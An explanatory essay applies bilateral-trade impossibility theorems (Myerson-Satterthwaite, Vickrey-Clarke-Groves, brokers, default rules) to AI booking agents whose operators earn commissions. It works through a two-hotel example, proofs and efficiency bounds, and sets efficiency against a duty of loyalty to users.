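# AI agents that profit from handling user requests: do impossibility theorems in the style of Myerson and Satterthwaite apply?

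## What is the problem when an AI agent gains from the choices it makes for a user?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as comparing products, filling in forms or paying for things. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the economics of such programs, defines them as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of a human principal. The company that operates the agent may gain from the choice itself, through a commission, an advertiser's payment, or data it can use elsewhere. The company can then prefer a different choice from the one that is best for the user.

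Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for joint decisions among self-interested people with private information. Two of its impossibility theorems seem relevant to AI agents. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that a buyer and a seller with private values generally cannot secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023) proved a different impossibility for an intermediary that chooses the outcome and has its own stake in it.

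Hotel booking is a useful example because AI agents already do it. By August 2026, Google's AI Mode was completing hotel bookings with ten partners in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*). Booking.com's agent Lola followed a month later and can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Online travel agencies earn a commission on each booking, and the rate varies by hotel. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that this gives the agency's software a built-in incentive to favour hotels with higher margins.

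### Two hotels and two numbers

Suppose a user asks an agent to book one of two hotels for a night. The rooms cost the same. Hotel A is closer to where the user has to be in the morning, and a booking there is worth $60 to the user beyond the price of the room, compared with $40 at hotel B. Hotel B pays the agent's operator a $30 commission, and hotel A pays nothing. The user also pays the operator a $5 fee for completing either booking. Together, the agent and its operator are the *intermediary*.

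| | Hotel A | Hotel B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user, after the room price | $60 | $40 |
| Fee from user to intermediary | $5 | $5 |
| Commission to the intermediary | $0 | $30 |
| The user ends up with | $55 | $35 |
| The intermediary ends up with | $5 | $35 |
| Sum for both | $60 | $70 |

B is the better choice for the two parties taken together. With a commission of $10, the sums would be $60 for A and $50 for B, so A would be better. B has the higher sum when the commission (*s*) is greater than the user's loss from staying at B instead of A (*d*, here $20).

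The user knows *d* but has not seen the contract between hotel B and the operator. The intermediary knows *s* but can only guess at *d*, perhaps from earlier bookings. *d* and *s* are each a *private value*, meaning that only one party knows it. A party's *utility* is its value minus what it pays, both measured in money. At hotel A the user's utility is $60 minus $5, and at hotel B the intermediary's utility is $30 plus the $5 it receives.

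The agent receives both the fee and the commission, but they affect its behaviour differently. Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden separate the two effects in a model of blockchains. Their intermediary is a block producer, which picks the pending transactions that go into the next block. It collects fees from users, and it may also value one block more than another, for instance because a user's trade lets the producer make a profitable trade right afterwards. Bahrani and colleagues call a producer *passive* if it cares only about fees and *active* if it also has such a value of its own. They deliberately let that value come from any source, even a bet with a friend, so commissions, advertising money and data can all enter the model in the same way. We can call all of these *side-value*.

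In the hotel example, a passive intermediary earns $5 either way and has no reason not to book A, while an active one has a $30 incentive to book B. The fee can also be zero, since Shahidi and colleagues expect some agents to be free to users and funded by advertising. The side-value is then all the operator earns.

### Whose gains count

Economists call a choice *efficient* if no other option has a higher sum of all parties' values. This sum includes side-value, but payments between the parties cancel out, so the $5 fee doesn't affect the last row of the table. Bahrani and colleagues also define welfare as the users' values plus the block producer's, and they add in a footnote that this measures the total value, not how the parties divide it.

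Efficiency is a contestable standard here. With a $30 commission, the efficient booking is B, even though the user came for help and would be $20 better off at A. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) instead starts from a duty of loyalty that developers owe users. Under this duty, developers may not put their own interests ahead of users' when shaping features that affect them. The argument concerns developers who profit from keeping users engaged, but it carries over to commissions. An agent that is loyal in this sense would ignore the $30 and book A. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), current agents have no such duty and could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge.

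The disagreement narrows if the intermediary can pay the user. If it books B and gives the user $25 of the commission, the user ends up with $60 instead of the $55 from A, and the intermediary ends up with $10 instead of $5. Someone who cares only about the user could accept that. The hard cases are bookings at B where the user gets none of the commission or never learns that there was one to share. Even sharing the commission might not satisfy a strict reading of loyalty, since *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* treats a conflict of interest as a breach even if it does no harm.

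The comparison also depends on which parties the sum includes. The example leaves out the hotels. If it included them, the commission would cancel out, as the fee does, and the comparison would depend on how much an extra guest is worth to each hotel. B presumably would not pay $30 for a guest who brings in less than that, but A loses the guest that B wins, so including all four parties could change the result.

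### Rules, reports and the revelation principle

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what the parties say or do into a choice and payments. Examples include "the agent books whatever it likes and charges $5" and an hour of haggling in a chat window.

Myerson and Satterthwaite use a simple form of bargaining as an illustration, and it can be applied to the agent's choice between A and B. The agent will book A, the *default*, unless the parties agree on B. The user names the payment they would require to accept B, and at the same time the intermediary names the sum it would pay. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the agent books B and the intermediary pays the user the midpoint. In this example, each side thinks the other's true value (*d*, the user's loss from B, or *s*, the intermediary's gain) is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $60. In one equilibrium (a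 pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), the user demands two thirds of *d* plus $15, and the intermediary offers two thirds of *s* plus $5. If *d* is $20 and *s* is $30, the user demands $28.33 and the intermediary offers $25. The agent books A, although B would be efficient, because the user overstated the loss and the intermediary understated the gain.

In a *direct mechanism*, each party reports its private value to a coordinator, who applies a fixed rule. By the *revelation principle*, any equilibrium of any mechanism has a direct counterpart with the same results, in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. In the proof, the coordinator collects *d* and *s*, works out what each party would have demanded or offered in the original game, and carries out the result. A party that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by making a different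 move in the original game, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe such a party as having an incentive to lie to itself.

The direct version of the haggling above books B if *s* exceeds *d* by at least $15, and has the intermediary pay the user one third of (*d* + *s* + $30). It is just as inefficient as the haggling. The principle is useful because it covers any negotiation, however many rounds it has and however sophisticated the software. To show that no negotiation can achieve some result, it is enough to show that no honest direct mechanism can.

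In the direct mechanism just described, an honest report is the user's best choice only on average. Suppose the commission is $50. A user who honestly reports $20 receives $33.33, but would have received $38.33 by reporting $35. However, the user does not know the commission, and a report of $35 forfeits the deal whenever the commission is below $50. Averaged over the commissions the user thinks possible, the honest report does best, provided that the intermediary also reports honestly. Such a mechanism is *Bayesian truthful*. A mechanism has the stronger property of being *dominant-strategy truthful* if each user has one best report whatever the others do and whatever the intermediary's side-value is. Bahrani and colleagues treat this property as a formal version of a good user experience, because the user can choose a report without guessing at anything. It would suit a hotel guest who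 doesn't know what commissions are typical.

Two further conditions concern money. *Voluntary participation* means that no party, knowing its own value but not the other's, expects to lose by taking part. The user with a *d* of $20 must expect to do at least as well as by refusing every deal and staying at A. Myerson and Satterthwaite use this version, which allows an occasional loss. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a textbook chapter by Nisan, uses a stricter version in which no party ever ends up worse off. *Budget balance* means that payments among the parties sum to zero, so the intermediary pays whatever the user receives for accepting B, and no outsider adds to it.

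### Buying honesty

Vickrey, Clarke and Groves found a general way to make honest reporting a dominant strategy and the choice efficient. The coordinator picks the option with the highest total reported value. Each party then receives the sum of the other parties' reported values for that option, possibly adjusted by an amount that the party's own report cannot influence.

We measure all values relative to the default, A. Moving to B is worth −$20 to the user and $30 to the intermediary. The sum is $10, so the agent books B. Each party then receives the other's value, so the user receives $30 and the intermediary pays $20. If the agent books A, nobody pays.

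The user cannot do better by lying. The user's report helps decide which hotel the agent books, but it doesn't affect the amount the user receives for B, which is always *s*. If the commission is $30, an honest user receives $30 for a loss of $20 and is $10 ahead. Claiming a loss of $35 would move the booking back to A and lose that $10. If the commission is $10, an honest user stays at A. Claiming a loss of only $5 would move the booking to B, and the user would receive $10 for a loss of $20. Reporting $20 is therefore best in both cases, and the user doesn't need to know the commission. The same reasoning applies to the intermediary, which pays *d* for B whatever it reports and so wants B exactly when the commission exceeds *d*.

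The intermediary pays in $20 and the user takes out $30, which leaves a $10 shortfall. Each party is honest because it receives the whole net gain from the move to B, which is $30 minus $20, or $10. The move produces that gain only once, so an outsider has to supply the second $10.

A different adjustment, Clarke's rule, can remove the deficit by making each party pay for the harm that its presence does to the others. With the commission at $30, the agent books B, the intermediary pays $20 for the user's loss, and the user receives nothing. With the commission at $10, the agent books A and the user pays $10 for the commission that the intermediary missed. This leaves a surplus, but compared with getting A and no deal, the user is $20 worse off in the first case and $10 worse off in the second, and would refuse to take part. Returning the surplus to the user would make it profitable to exaggerate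 *d* again. Nisan shows that the problem does not depend on these particular numbers. Apart from such adjustments, only one set of payments makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy while keeping the choice efficient, and if no party may end up worse off than without a deal, someone has to subsidise the trade.

### Agreeing on a choice and carrying it out

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is about whether the user and the intermediary can agree on the efficient choice when each knows one of the two numbers, either may refuse, and nobody subsidises them. It requires only Bayesian truthfulness, which is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness and so might seem to leave room for a balanced budget.

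The discussion so far assumes a neutral coordinator who collects the reports and follows the rule. With an AI agent, the coordinator is usually the intermediary itself. The user tells a program that A is worth $20 more, and the same program makes the booking, for which its operator collects the commission. Whether the user can trust the intermediary to make the choice that the rule prescribes is therefore a separate question. Shahidi and colleagues similarly divide the design of AI agents into finding out what users want and making sure that the agent acts on it.

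Bahrani and colleagues build this problem into their model. A block producer has sole control over the block it publishes, so the mechanism can only recommend a block. The producer will follow the recommendation only if no other block would give it more in fees and private value combined. Adapted to AI agents, their term for a mechanism that always meets this condition is *intermediary-compatible*. The rule "Book the hotel the user prefers, for $5" does not meet it, because the intermediary gets $5 from booking A and $35 from booking B. The user could offer a higher fee for A, but the extra fee would have to be at least as large as the commission to draw the intermediary away from B, and the user does not know the commission.

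## What does the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem prove?

The theorem concerns one seller, who owns a single indivisible object, and one potential buyer. The object is worth *c* to the seller and *v* to the buyer. These values are independent random draws, *c* from the interval [*a*₁, *b*₁] and *v* from the interval [*a*₂, *b*₂]. Each party knows their own value but knows only how the other's is drawn. Both draws have positive probability density over their whole intervals, so neither party can rule out any range of values within the other's interval. Trade is efficient when *v* exceeds *c*, and it then produces a gain of *v* − *c*.

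Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if the two intervals overlap, no mechanism can achieve efficient trade with Bayesian truthfulness, voluntary participation and no outside subsidy. In the hotel example, the user corresponds to the seller, because the user can give up hotel A for a price, and the intermediary corresponds to the buyer.

Vickrey showed that a mechanism cannot be both efficient and budget-balanced if honesty has to be a dominant strategy. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet weakened that requirement to Bayesian truthfulness and found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy. But in those mechanisms, some people who know their own value expect to do worse than if no trade took place. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this defect is unavoidable in trade between two parties.

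### The proof

For any Bayesian truthful mechanism, let *P*₂(*v*) be the chance that a buyer who reports *v* gets the object, averaged over the seller's possible values, and let *U*₂(*v*) be the expected gain of an honest buyer with value *v*.

Suppose this buyer reports a lower value, *v*′. The buyer then gets the object with chance *P*₂(*v*′) and pays what an honest buyer with value *v*′ would pay, but the object is worth *v* − *v*′ more to this buyer. The lie therefore yields *U*₂(*v*′) + (*v* − *v*′)*P*₂(*v*′). Honesty must do at least as well, so *U*₂(*v*) has to exceed *U*₂(*v*′) by at least (*v* − *v*′)*P*₂(*v*′). A buyer with value *v*′ must likewise have no reason to report *v*, and this limits the difference to at most (*v* − *v*′)*P*₂(*v*). As *v*′ approaches *v*, the two limits meet. The buyer's expected gain therefore rises with *v* at the rate *P*₂(*v*):

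*U*₂(*v*) = *U*₂(*a*₂) + ∫ *P*₂(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *a*₂ to *v*.

The payments no longer appear. Once a designer has decided who trades in which cases, truthfulness fixes how much more each buyer must gain than the buyer with the lowest value. Economists call this extra gain an *information rent*. The same argument applies to the seller in reverse, because a seller with a low value has the most to gain from trade. If *P*₁(*c*) is the chance that a seller who reports *c* sells the object, then

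*U*₁(*c*) = *U*₁(*b*₁) + ∫ *P*₁(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *c* to *b*₁.

The next step is to average these gains over all possible values. Let *F*₁(*t*) be the probability that the seller's value is at most *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) the same for the buyer. The rent that arises at *t* goes to every buyer with a value above *t*, and the probability of such a buyer is 1 − *F*₂(*t*). Buyers' rents therefore average ∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*))*P*₂(*t*) d*t*, and sellers' rents average ∫ *F*₁(*t*)*P*₁(*t*) d*t*. Without outside money, whatever the buyer pays the seller receives, so the parties' gains must add up to the gain from trade. This gives the budget condition:

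expected gain from trade = *U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) + buyers' average rent + sellers' average rent.

Under the efficient rule, a buyer with value *t* gets the object whenever the seller's value is below *t*, so *P*₂(*t*) = *F*₁(*t*). A seller with value *t* sells whenever the buyer's value is above *t*, so *P*₁(*t*) = 1 − *F*₂(*t*). Both average rents are then integrals of the same expression, (1 − *F*₂(*t*))*F*₁(*t*).

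*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the expected gain from trade is also an integral of this expression. The gain *v* − *c* is the length of the price interval between *c* and *v*. Its average is therefore the integral, over all prices *t*, of the chance that *t* lies above *c* and below *v*, which is *F*₁(*t*)(1 − *F*₂(*t*)).

The three integrals differ only in their ranges. The gain from trade runs from *a*₁ to *b*₂, the buyers' rents from *a*₂ to *b*₂, and the sellers' rents from *a*₁ to *b*₁. Together the rents use up the whole gain and count the overlap of the two intervals twice. They therefore exceed the gain by

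∫ (1 − *F*₂(*t*))*F*₁(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *a*₂ to *b*₁.

This integral is positive, because for any price inside the overlap there is some chance that the seller's value is below it and the buyer's is above it. The budget condition then makes *U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) negative, so either the seller with the highest value or the buyer with the lowest expects to lose and will refuse to take part. The integral is also the smallest outside subsidy that could make efficient trade possible.

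Myerson and Satterthwaite also prove a converse, which covers any trading rule under which the buyer's chance of trading never falls as *v* rises and the seller's never rises as *c* rises. If the budget condition leaves *U*₁(*b*₁) + *U*₂(*a*₂) at zero or more, some set of payments makes the rule truthful and acceptable to both. In their construction, the buyer may have to pay even when no trade takes place, which is possible because voluntary participation concerns only the expected gain.

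### Values spread evenly between 0 and 1

Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then *F*₁(*t*) and *F*₂(*t*) both equal *t*, and the required subsidy is the integral of (1 − *t*)*t* from 0 to 1, or 1/6. Because the two intervals coincide, the subsidy equals the entire expected gain from trade. On the $0 to $60 scale of the hotel haggling, the gain and the subsidy would each average $10 per request. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which give each party the whole gain, have the same average shortfall, so requiring only Bayesian truthfulness does not reduce the subsidy here.

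Without a subsidy, a mechanism meets the budget condition only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 on average among the trades it carries out. The efficient rule fails this condition because its average is only 1/3. A designer can raise the average by giving up the trades with the smallest gains. If the parties trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, the average is exactly 1/2, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other feasible rule has a higher expected gain.

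This rule loses seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the expected gain falls only from 1/6 to 9/64. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, gives the share of the gain that remains as 84.375%.

A simple bargaining game can reach this maximum. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a game of sealed offers, and the haggling over hotel B was its split-the-difference version on a $60 scale. On the scale from 0 to 1, in the equilibrium they describe, the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller who asked for slightly more would earn half of the increase on every deal that still went through, but would lose the deals where the buyer's offer was only just high enough. At the equilibrium ask, these two effects balance. The two sides trade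 exactly when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, which is the best feasible rule.

But the rules of the game do not guarantee this result. Schottmüller notes that Leininger, Linhart and Radner found other equilibria of the same game, with expected gains anywhere between zero and the maximum.

### What each assumption does

*Voluntary participation* matters because the parties already know their values when they decide whether to take part. In the uniform case, if trade is efficient and unsubsidized, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 have a combined expected loss of 1/6. If they share it equally, each loses 1/12, but averaged over all possible values, each side gains 1/12. Both parties would therefore agree to take part if they had to commit before learning their values, but a buyer who already knew that *v* was below about 0.41 would refuse.

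*Overlapping intervals* make it uncertain whether trade is worthwhile. If the lowest possible *v* is above the highest possible *c*, trade is always efficient, and any fixed price between the two achieves it without anyone having to report *v* or *c*.

*Positive density* ensures that traders always have neighbouring values to imitate. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which efficient trade is possible without it. The seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trade is worthwhile only between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. A fixed price of 2, which either party may refuse, produces exactly this trade, so the mechanism is efficient, truthful and voluntary. If we add even a tiny density over the intervals from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 3, the theorem applies again.

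This example also shows that the subsidy needed for perfect efficiency can be large even when the loss from doing without it is negligible. With the tiny density added, the subsidy formula gives about 1/2, which is the whole expected gain from trade. But the price of 2 still captures nearly all of that gain, since it fails only for the rare values in between.

The proof uses *independence* when it averages over the other party's values. In that step, a buyer's own value must not change the probabilities the buyer assigns to the seller's possible values. When values are correlated, full efficiency is sometimes possible.

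*Exact knowledge of one's own value* increases the rents. In the uniform case again, Schottmüller lets the buyer learn only whether *v* is above 1/3 and the seller only whether *c* is below 2/3. If they trade at a price of 1/2 whenever both conditions hold, their expected gain is 4/27, or 88.9% of the maximum, which is more than the best mechanism achieves for fully informed parties. Some of these trades are wasteful because *c* exceeds *v*, but coarser information also gives each party fewer ways to misreport. Schottmüller's numerical search reached 97.5% by dividing the values more finely, into a few categories.

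*Quasi-linear utility* is value minus payment, so an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. The proof relies on this assumption to cancel the payments when summing the two parties' gains. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption and find that efficient trade can become possible.

In their worked example, a person's utility equals their money if they don't have the object. Having the object multiplies that utility by one plus their private value, so the object is worth more to someone with more money. Suppose the buyer and the seller have $100 each. They toss a coin, and the winner takes both the object and the $200. Neither has to report a private value, so neither can lie about it. A seller with a private value of 0.5 starts with a utility of 150 and has an even chance of ending with 300 or nothing, which also averages 150.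 A buyer with a private value of 0.3 goes from 100 to an average of 130.

The result is efficient in the sense that no other arrangement would make one party better off without hurting the other. Garratt and Pycia have to use this definition because sums of money no longer measure total welfare. The coin toss may leave the object with the party that has the lower private value, but the object and the money are most useful together, so splitting them between the parties would waste some of their value.

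Their general theorem covers risk-averse parties whose willingness to pay for the object rises with their wealth. Efficient trade is then possible if utility does not depend too strongly on private information. In the later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia (2023) add that sufficiently strong risk aversion or wealth effects also make it possible. Risk aversion and wealth effects matter most for valuable assets. The scope for efficient trade shrinks as utility approaches the quasi-linear form, so the result helps little with purchases that hardly affect a person's wealth.

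The remaining assumptions concern what the parties trade and who owns it. The theorem requires one party to start with the whole object. Schottmüller reports Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer's finding that partners who each own a large enough share of an asset can divide it efficiently. McAfee notes that efficient exchange is sometimes possible if the good is divisible, and that with many buyers and sellers, the loss per trader shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number on the smaller side of the market. Ausubel and Deneckere showed that parties who bargain over a longer time can eventually make every worthwhile trade, but they lose as much from the delay as they would have from the missed trades.

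### How much trade survives

The *first best* is the expected gain under the efficient rule, and the *second best* is the highest expected gain that a truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism can reach. In the uniform case, the second best is 84% of the first best. Until recently, nobody knew how low this ratio could fall for other distributions. Deng and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is always at least 1/8.23 (about 12%), and Fei raised this bound to 1/3.15 (about 32%) in the same year. The lowest ratio in any known example was about 73.6%.

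Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that for any independent, nonnegative values with a finite expected gain from trade, the second best is at least half of the first best, and that no higher fraction holds in general. In their worst cases, only trade between a seller with value 0 and a buyer with value 1 brings in more than it costs in rents. The best mechanism uses that surplus to fund trades in which one party is at an extreme, but it must give up all trades between two intermediate values. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a general class of markets with more complicated goods on both sides.

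More of the first best can be achieved when the distributions are less extreme. A distribution has a *monotone hazard rate* if the chance that a value is about x, given that it is at least x, never falls as x rises. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all qualify. Liu and colleagues report a follow-up result by three of them, which shows that at least 72% of the first best can be achieved if the buyer's distribution has this property and both values are bounded.

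These guarantees apply to Bayesian truthful mechanisms, whose designer must know how the values are distributed. Hagerty and Rogerson showed that if honesty must be a dominant strategy, the budget must balance and no one may ever lose, then essentially the only mechanisms left are fixed prices, possibly chosen at random. A fixed price often works well. McAfee proved that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the two medians secures at least half of the first-best gains from trade, because each party accepts such a price at least half of the time. Proportional losses tend to be largest when the seller usually values the object more than the buyer does and there is little to gain from trade.

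No such guarantee holds for all distributions. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) studies mechanisms that collect more from the buyer than they give to the seller and destroy the difference. Destroying money never helps in Bayesian truthful mechanisms, but in dominant-strategy mechanisms that also use chance, it can multiply the traders' gains many times over in some cases. But these mechanisms still cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the first best, however small, even if the destroyed money is counted as a gain.

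### A broker who seeks profit

Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a buyer and a seller who can trade only through a broker. The broker may pay the seller less than it charges the buyer and keep the difference, or it may subsidise the trade. It is a passive intermediary that never owns the object and has no private value for it. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the broker follows the rules it announces.

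The broker's profit is the gain from trade minus what the parties keep, including their information rents. If it lets a buyer with value *v* trade more often, it must also leave more to every buyer with a higher value. The broker therefore counts the buyer's value as *v* − (1 − *F*₂(*v*))/*f*₂(*v*), where *f*₂ is the density of the buyer's values. For the same reason, it counts the seller's value as *c* + *F*₁(*c*)/*f*₁(*c*). If both adjusted values rise with the true ones, the broker profits most by arranging a trade whenever the buyer's adjusted value is at least as high as the seller's. The best rule for the traders multiplies the same adjustments by a weight below one, just large enough to balance the budget. In the uniform case, that weight is one third.

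With uniform values, the adjusted values are 2*v* − 1 for the buyer and 2*c* for the seller, so the broker arranges a trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. It charges the buyer *c* + 1/2 and pays the seller *v* − 1/2. As with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, a party's own report does not affect its price, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy for both.

| Rule for uniform values | When the parties trade | Chance of trade | Expected gain | Share of first best |
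|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, with a subsidy of 1/6 | *v* exceeds *c* | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best without a subsidy | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* above it | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

The expected gain in the last row includes the broker's profit of 1/24. The buyer and the seller share the other 1/24, which is less than a third of what they could have gained without the broker.

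When the buyer's and seller's values are uniformly distributed, trade through a broker achieves half of the first-best gains from trade in the worst case. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this lower bound holds whatever the two intervals are. The paper also considers a broker who posts one price for the buyer and another for the seller. The gains are then at least 1/36 of the first best if both values come from the same distribution and it has a monotone hazard rate.

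For distributions in general, the surviving share can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value exceeds some price is inversely proportional to that price, up to a very high cap. If the broker doubles its price, it sells half as often and takes in the same revenue, but it also buys the object from the seller only half as often. It therefore sets a price near the cap, and nearly all worthwhile trades disappear. A mechanism designed for the traders would still secure at least half of the first best. Hajiaghayi and colleagues find that the broker can do this much damage even when the two parties' values have the same distribution, or when it knows one party's value exactly.

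The broker in these examples knows the distributions and can set its prices accordingly. A broker with less information may leave more trade intact. If both values come from the same distribution and the broker has seen only one earlier value from each side, it could charge the buyer the higher of the two and pay the seller the lower. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that this preserves at least a twelfth of the first best, whatever the distribution. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) shows that, with monotone hazard rates, simple mechanisms based on one earlier value from each side secure a fixed fraction of both the first best and the highest profit the broker could have made.

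## When does side-value turn a user's request into a Myerson-Satterthwaite problem?

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns an object that one party may sell to another. An agent that books a hotel does not sell the user an object, but the theorem can still apply if one party must give something up for the other to gain. The default determines what the parties give up.

The economists cited in this section, including Myerson and Satterthwaite, do not write about AI agents. The application to agents below and the numbers in its examples are new and derived from their theorems. These derivations assume a neutral coordinator whose rules both parties obey.

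To translate a request into the theorem's terms, we fix the default and ask what each party would gain or lose if the agent did something else. The party that would lose is the seller, with its loss as *c*, and the party that would gain is the buyer, with its gain as *v*. The theorem rules out full efficiency if the ranges of possible losses and gains overlap and its other assumptions hold.

### Serving or refusing a request

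Suppose the agent can carry out a request or refuse it, and refusal is the default. Carrying out the request costs the intermediary something, such as computing time, but also brings in side-value. The intermediary's *net cost* is the cost minus the side-value. The intermediary is the seller, the user is the buyer, and carrying out the request is efficient if the user value exceeds the net cost.

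Side-value will often cover the cost of every request. Suppose an answer costs the operator 2 cents and an advertisement beside it earns between 3 and 10 cents. The net cost then lies between −8 and −1 cents. If the answer never has negative value to the user, serving every request is efficient, and a price of zero achieves this. The operator gains from every request and no user loses, so nobody has to report a private value. The theorem therefore does not apply, even if only the operator knows the advertising revenue.

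For a longer task, the net cost may overlap with the user value. Suppose the task costs $1, the side-value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $2, and the user value anywhere from $0 to $1. The net cost then ranges from −$1 to $1. Three quarters of these requests are worth serving, for an expected gain of 58 cents per request. By the subsidy formula, full efficiency would require an outside subsidy of 33 cents per request.

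Free service still does fairly well here if the operator may refuse requests. It serves the half of requests that bring in more than $1 of side-value, which yields 50 of the 58 cents, or 86%. No other fixed price does better. The best unsubsidised mechanism yields 92% by serving a request when the user value and the side-value together exceed the cost by at least 42 cents.

In this example, private side-value makes some requests worth serving and gives the intermediary something to understate. Without side-value, no request would be worth serving, because no user values the task at more than its cost. If there were no side-value and the cost were known, only the user would have private information, and the operator could charge its cost.

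Setting the price at zero can settle whether the agent serves the user, but not which option the agent picks, and most commissions depend on that choice.

### Steering the user to another hotel

In the hotel example, if A is the default, the user sells the intermediary the right to steer the booking to B. The switch to B lowers the user's value by *d* and brings the intermediary *s*. If B is the default, the intermediary is the seller, and the user has to pay it to give up its commission and book A.

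| | A is the default | B is the default |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement moves the booking to | B | A |
| Seller and loss | User, *d* | Intermediary, *s* |
| Buyer and gain | Intermediary, *s* | User, *d* |
| Who pays | Intermediary | User |
| The move is efficient if | *s* exceeds *d* | *d* exceeds *s* |
| Subsidy if both values are uniform on 0 to 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

On the $0 to $60 scale of the earlier haggling example, the subsidy is $10 per request in both columns. The theorem applies whenever the ranges of *d* and *s* overlap, including when *d* is sometimes negative because the user prefers B. If the commission always exceeds the largest loss a user could suffer, for instance because the hotels are nearly identical, the theorem does not apply and a fixed payment to the user is efficient. If the commission is always smaller than the user's loss, the agent should book A every time.

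Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome regardless of who holds the rights at the start. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, stress that this requires full information, and the hotel example supports them. Under the best unsubsidised rule for uniform values, the parties switch from the default hotel only if the switch gains at least $15. When *d* and *s* are less than $15 apart, as with a *d* of $20 and an *s* of $30, the agent books whichever hotel is the default. This happens in seven of every sixteen requests.

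The default also affects the size of the subsidy if one party tends to have more at stake. Suppose *d* is still uniform between 0 and 1, but *s* is the larger of two such draws, so it averages 2/3. The subsidy is 1/4 if A is the default but only 1/12 if B is, because the parties then need an agreement only when *d* exceeds *s*, which happens in one request out of three.

Segal and Whinston prove a general version of this result in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*. When two parties bargain over one object, the required subsidy is smallest if the object initially belongs to the party with the higher expected value for it. They call this the best property right when bargaining alone cannot be efficient. In the example, this rule would make B the default, since the intermediary usually gains more from B than the user loses.

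This argument concerns total value, but a duty of loyalty to the user would favor A as the default. Users who prefer A would then receive money for giving it up, whereas with B as the default they pay for a choice they might have expected the agent to make anyway.

### Leaving the default to a lottery

The right to choose can also be divided between the parties. Suppose that, if the parties don't agree, the agent books B with probability *q* and A otherwise.

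This default fits the model in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987), where partners each own a share of an asset and want to transfer all of it to whoever values it most. In the hotel example, the asset is the right to choose the hotel. That right is worth *d* to the user, who would choose A, and *s* to the intermediary, who would choose B. Since both parties care only about average gains, a lottery that picks B with probability *q* is equivalent to the intermediary owning a share *q* of the right and the user owning the rest.

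Cramton and colleagues assume that all values are independent draws from the same distribution. They prove that equal partners can always dissolve their partnership efficiently, without a subsidy and with everyone taking part willingly. If one party owns the whole asset, this is impossible, even with many potential buyers.

For uniform values between 0 and 1, we can work out which lotteries are sufficiently balanced. Consider Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which give each party the whole gain from replacing the lottery with the efficient hotel. If *s* exceeds *d*, the gain is (1 − *q*)(*s* − *d*), because the lottery would have picked the wrong hotel with probability 1 − *q*. If *d* exceeds *s*, the gain is *q*(*d* − *s*). Averaged over the possible values of *s*, a user with loss *d* therefore expects to gain

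(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)²/2 + *q*·*d*²/2.

This is smallest when *d* equals 1 − *q*, where it comes to *q*(1 − *q*)/2. The coordinator can charge every user this amount for taking part without driving anyone away. The same calculation for the intermediary gives the same amount. Since the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments fall short by 1/6 on average, whatever *q* is, the remaining subsidy is

1/6 − *q*(1 − *q*).

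When *q* is 0 or 1, this equals the subsidy in the hotel table. It is zero when *q* is about 21% or about 79%. Between these values, efficient agreement needs no subsidy, which agrees with Cramton and colleagues' result that the larger partner may own at most 79%. A coin toss (*q* = 1/2) leaves the coordinator with a surplus of 1/12, or $5 per request on the $60 scale.

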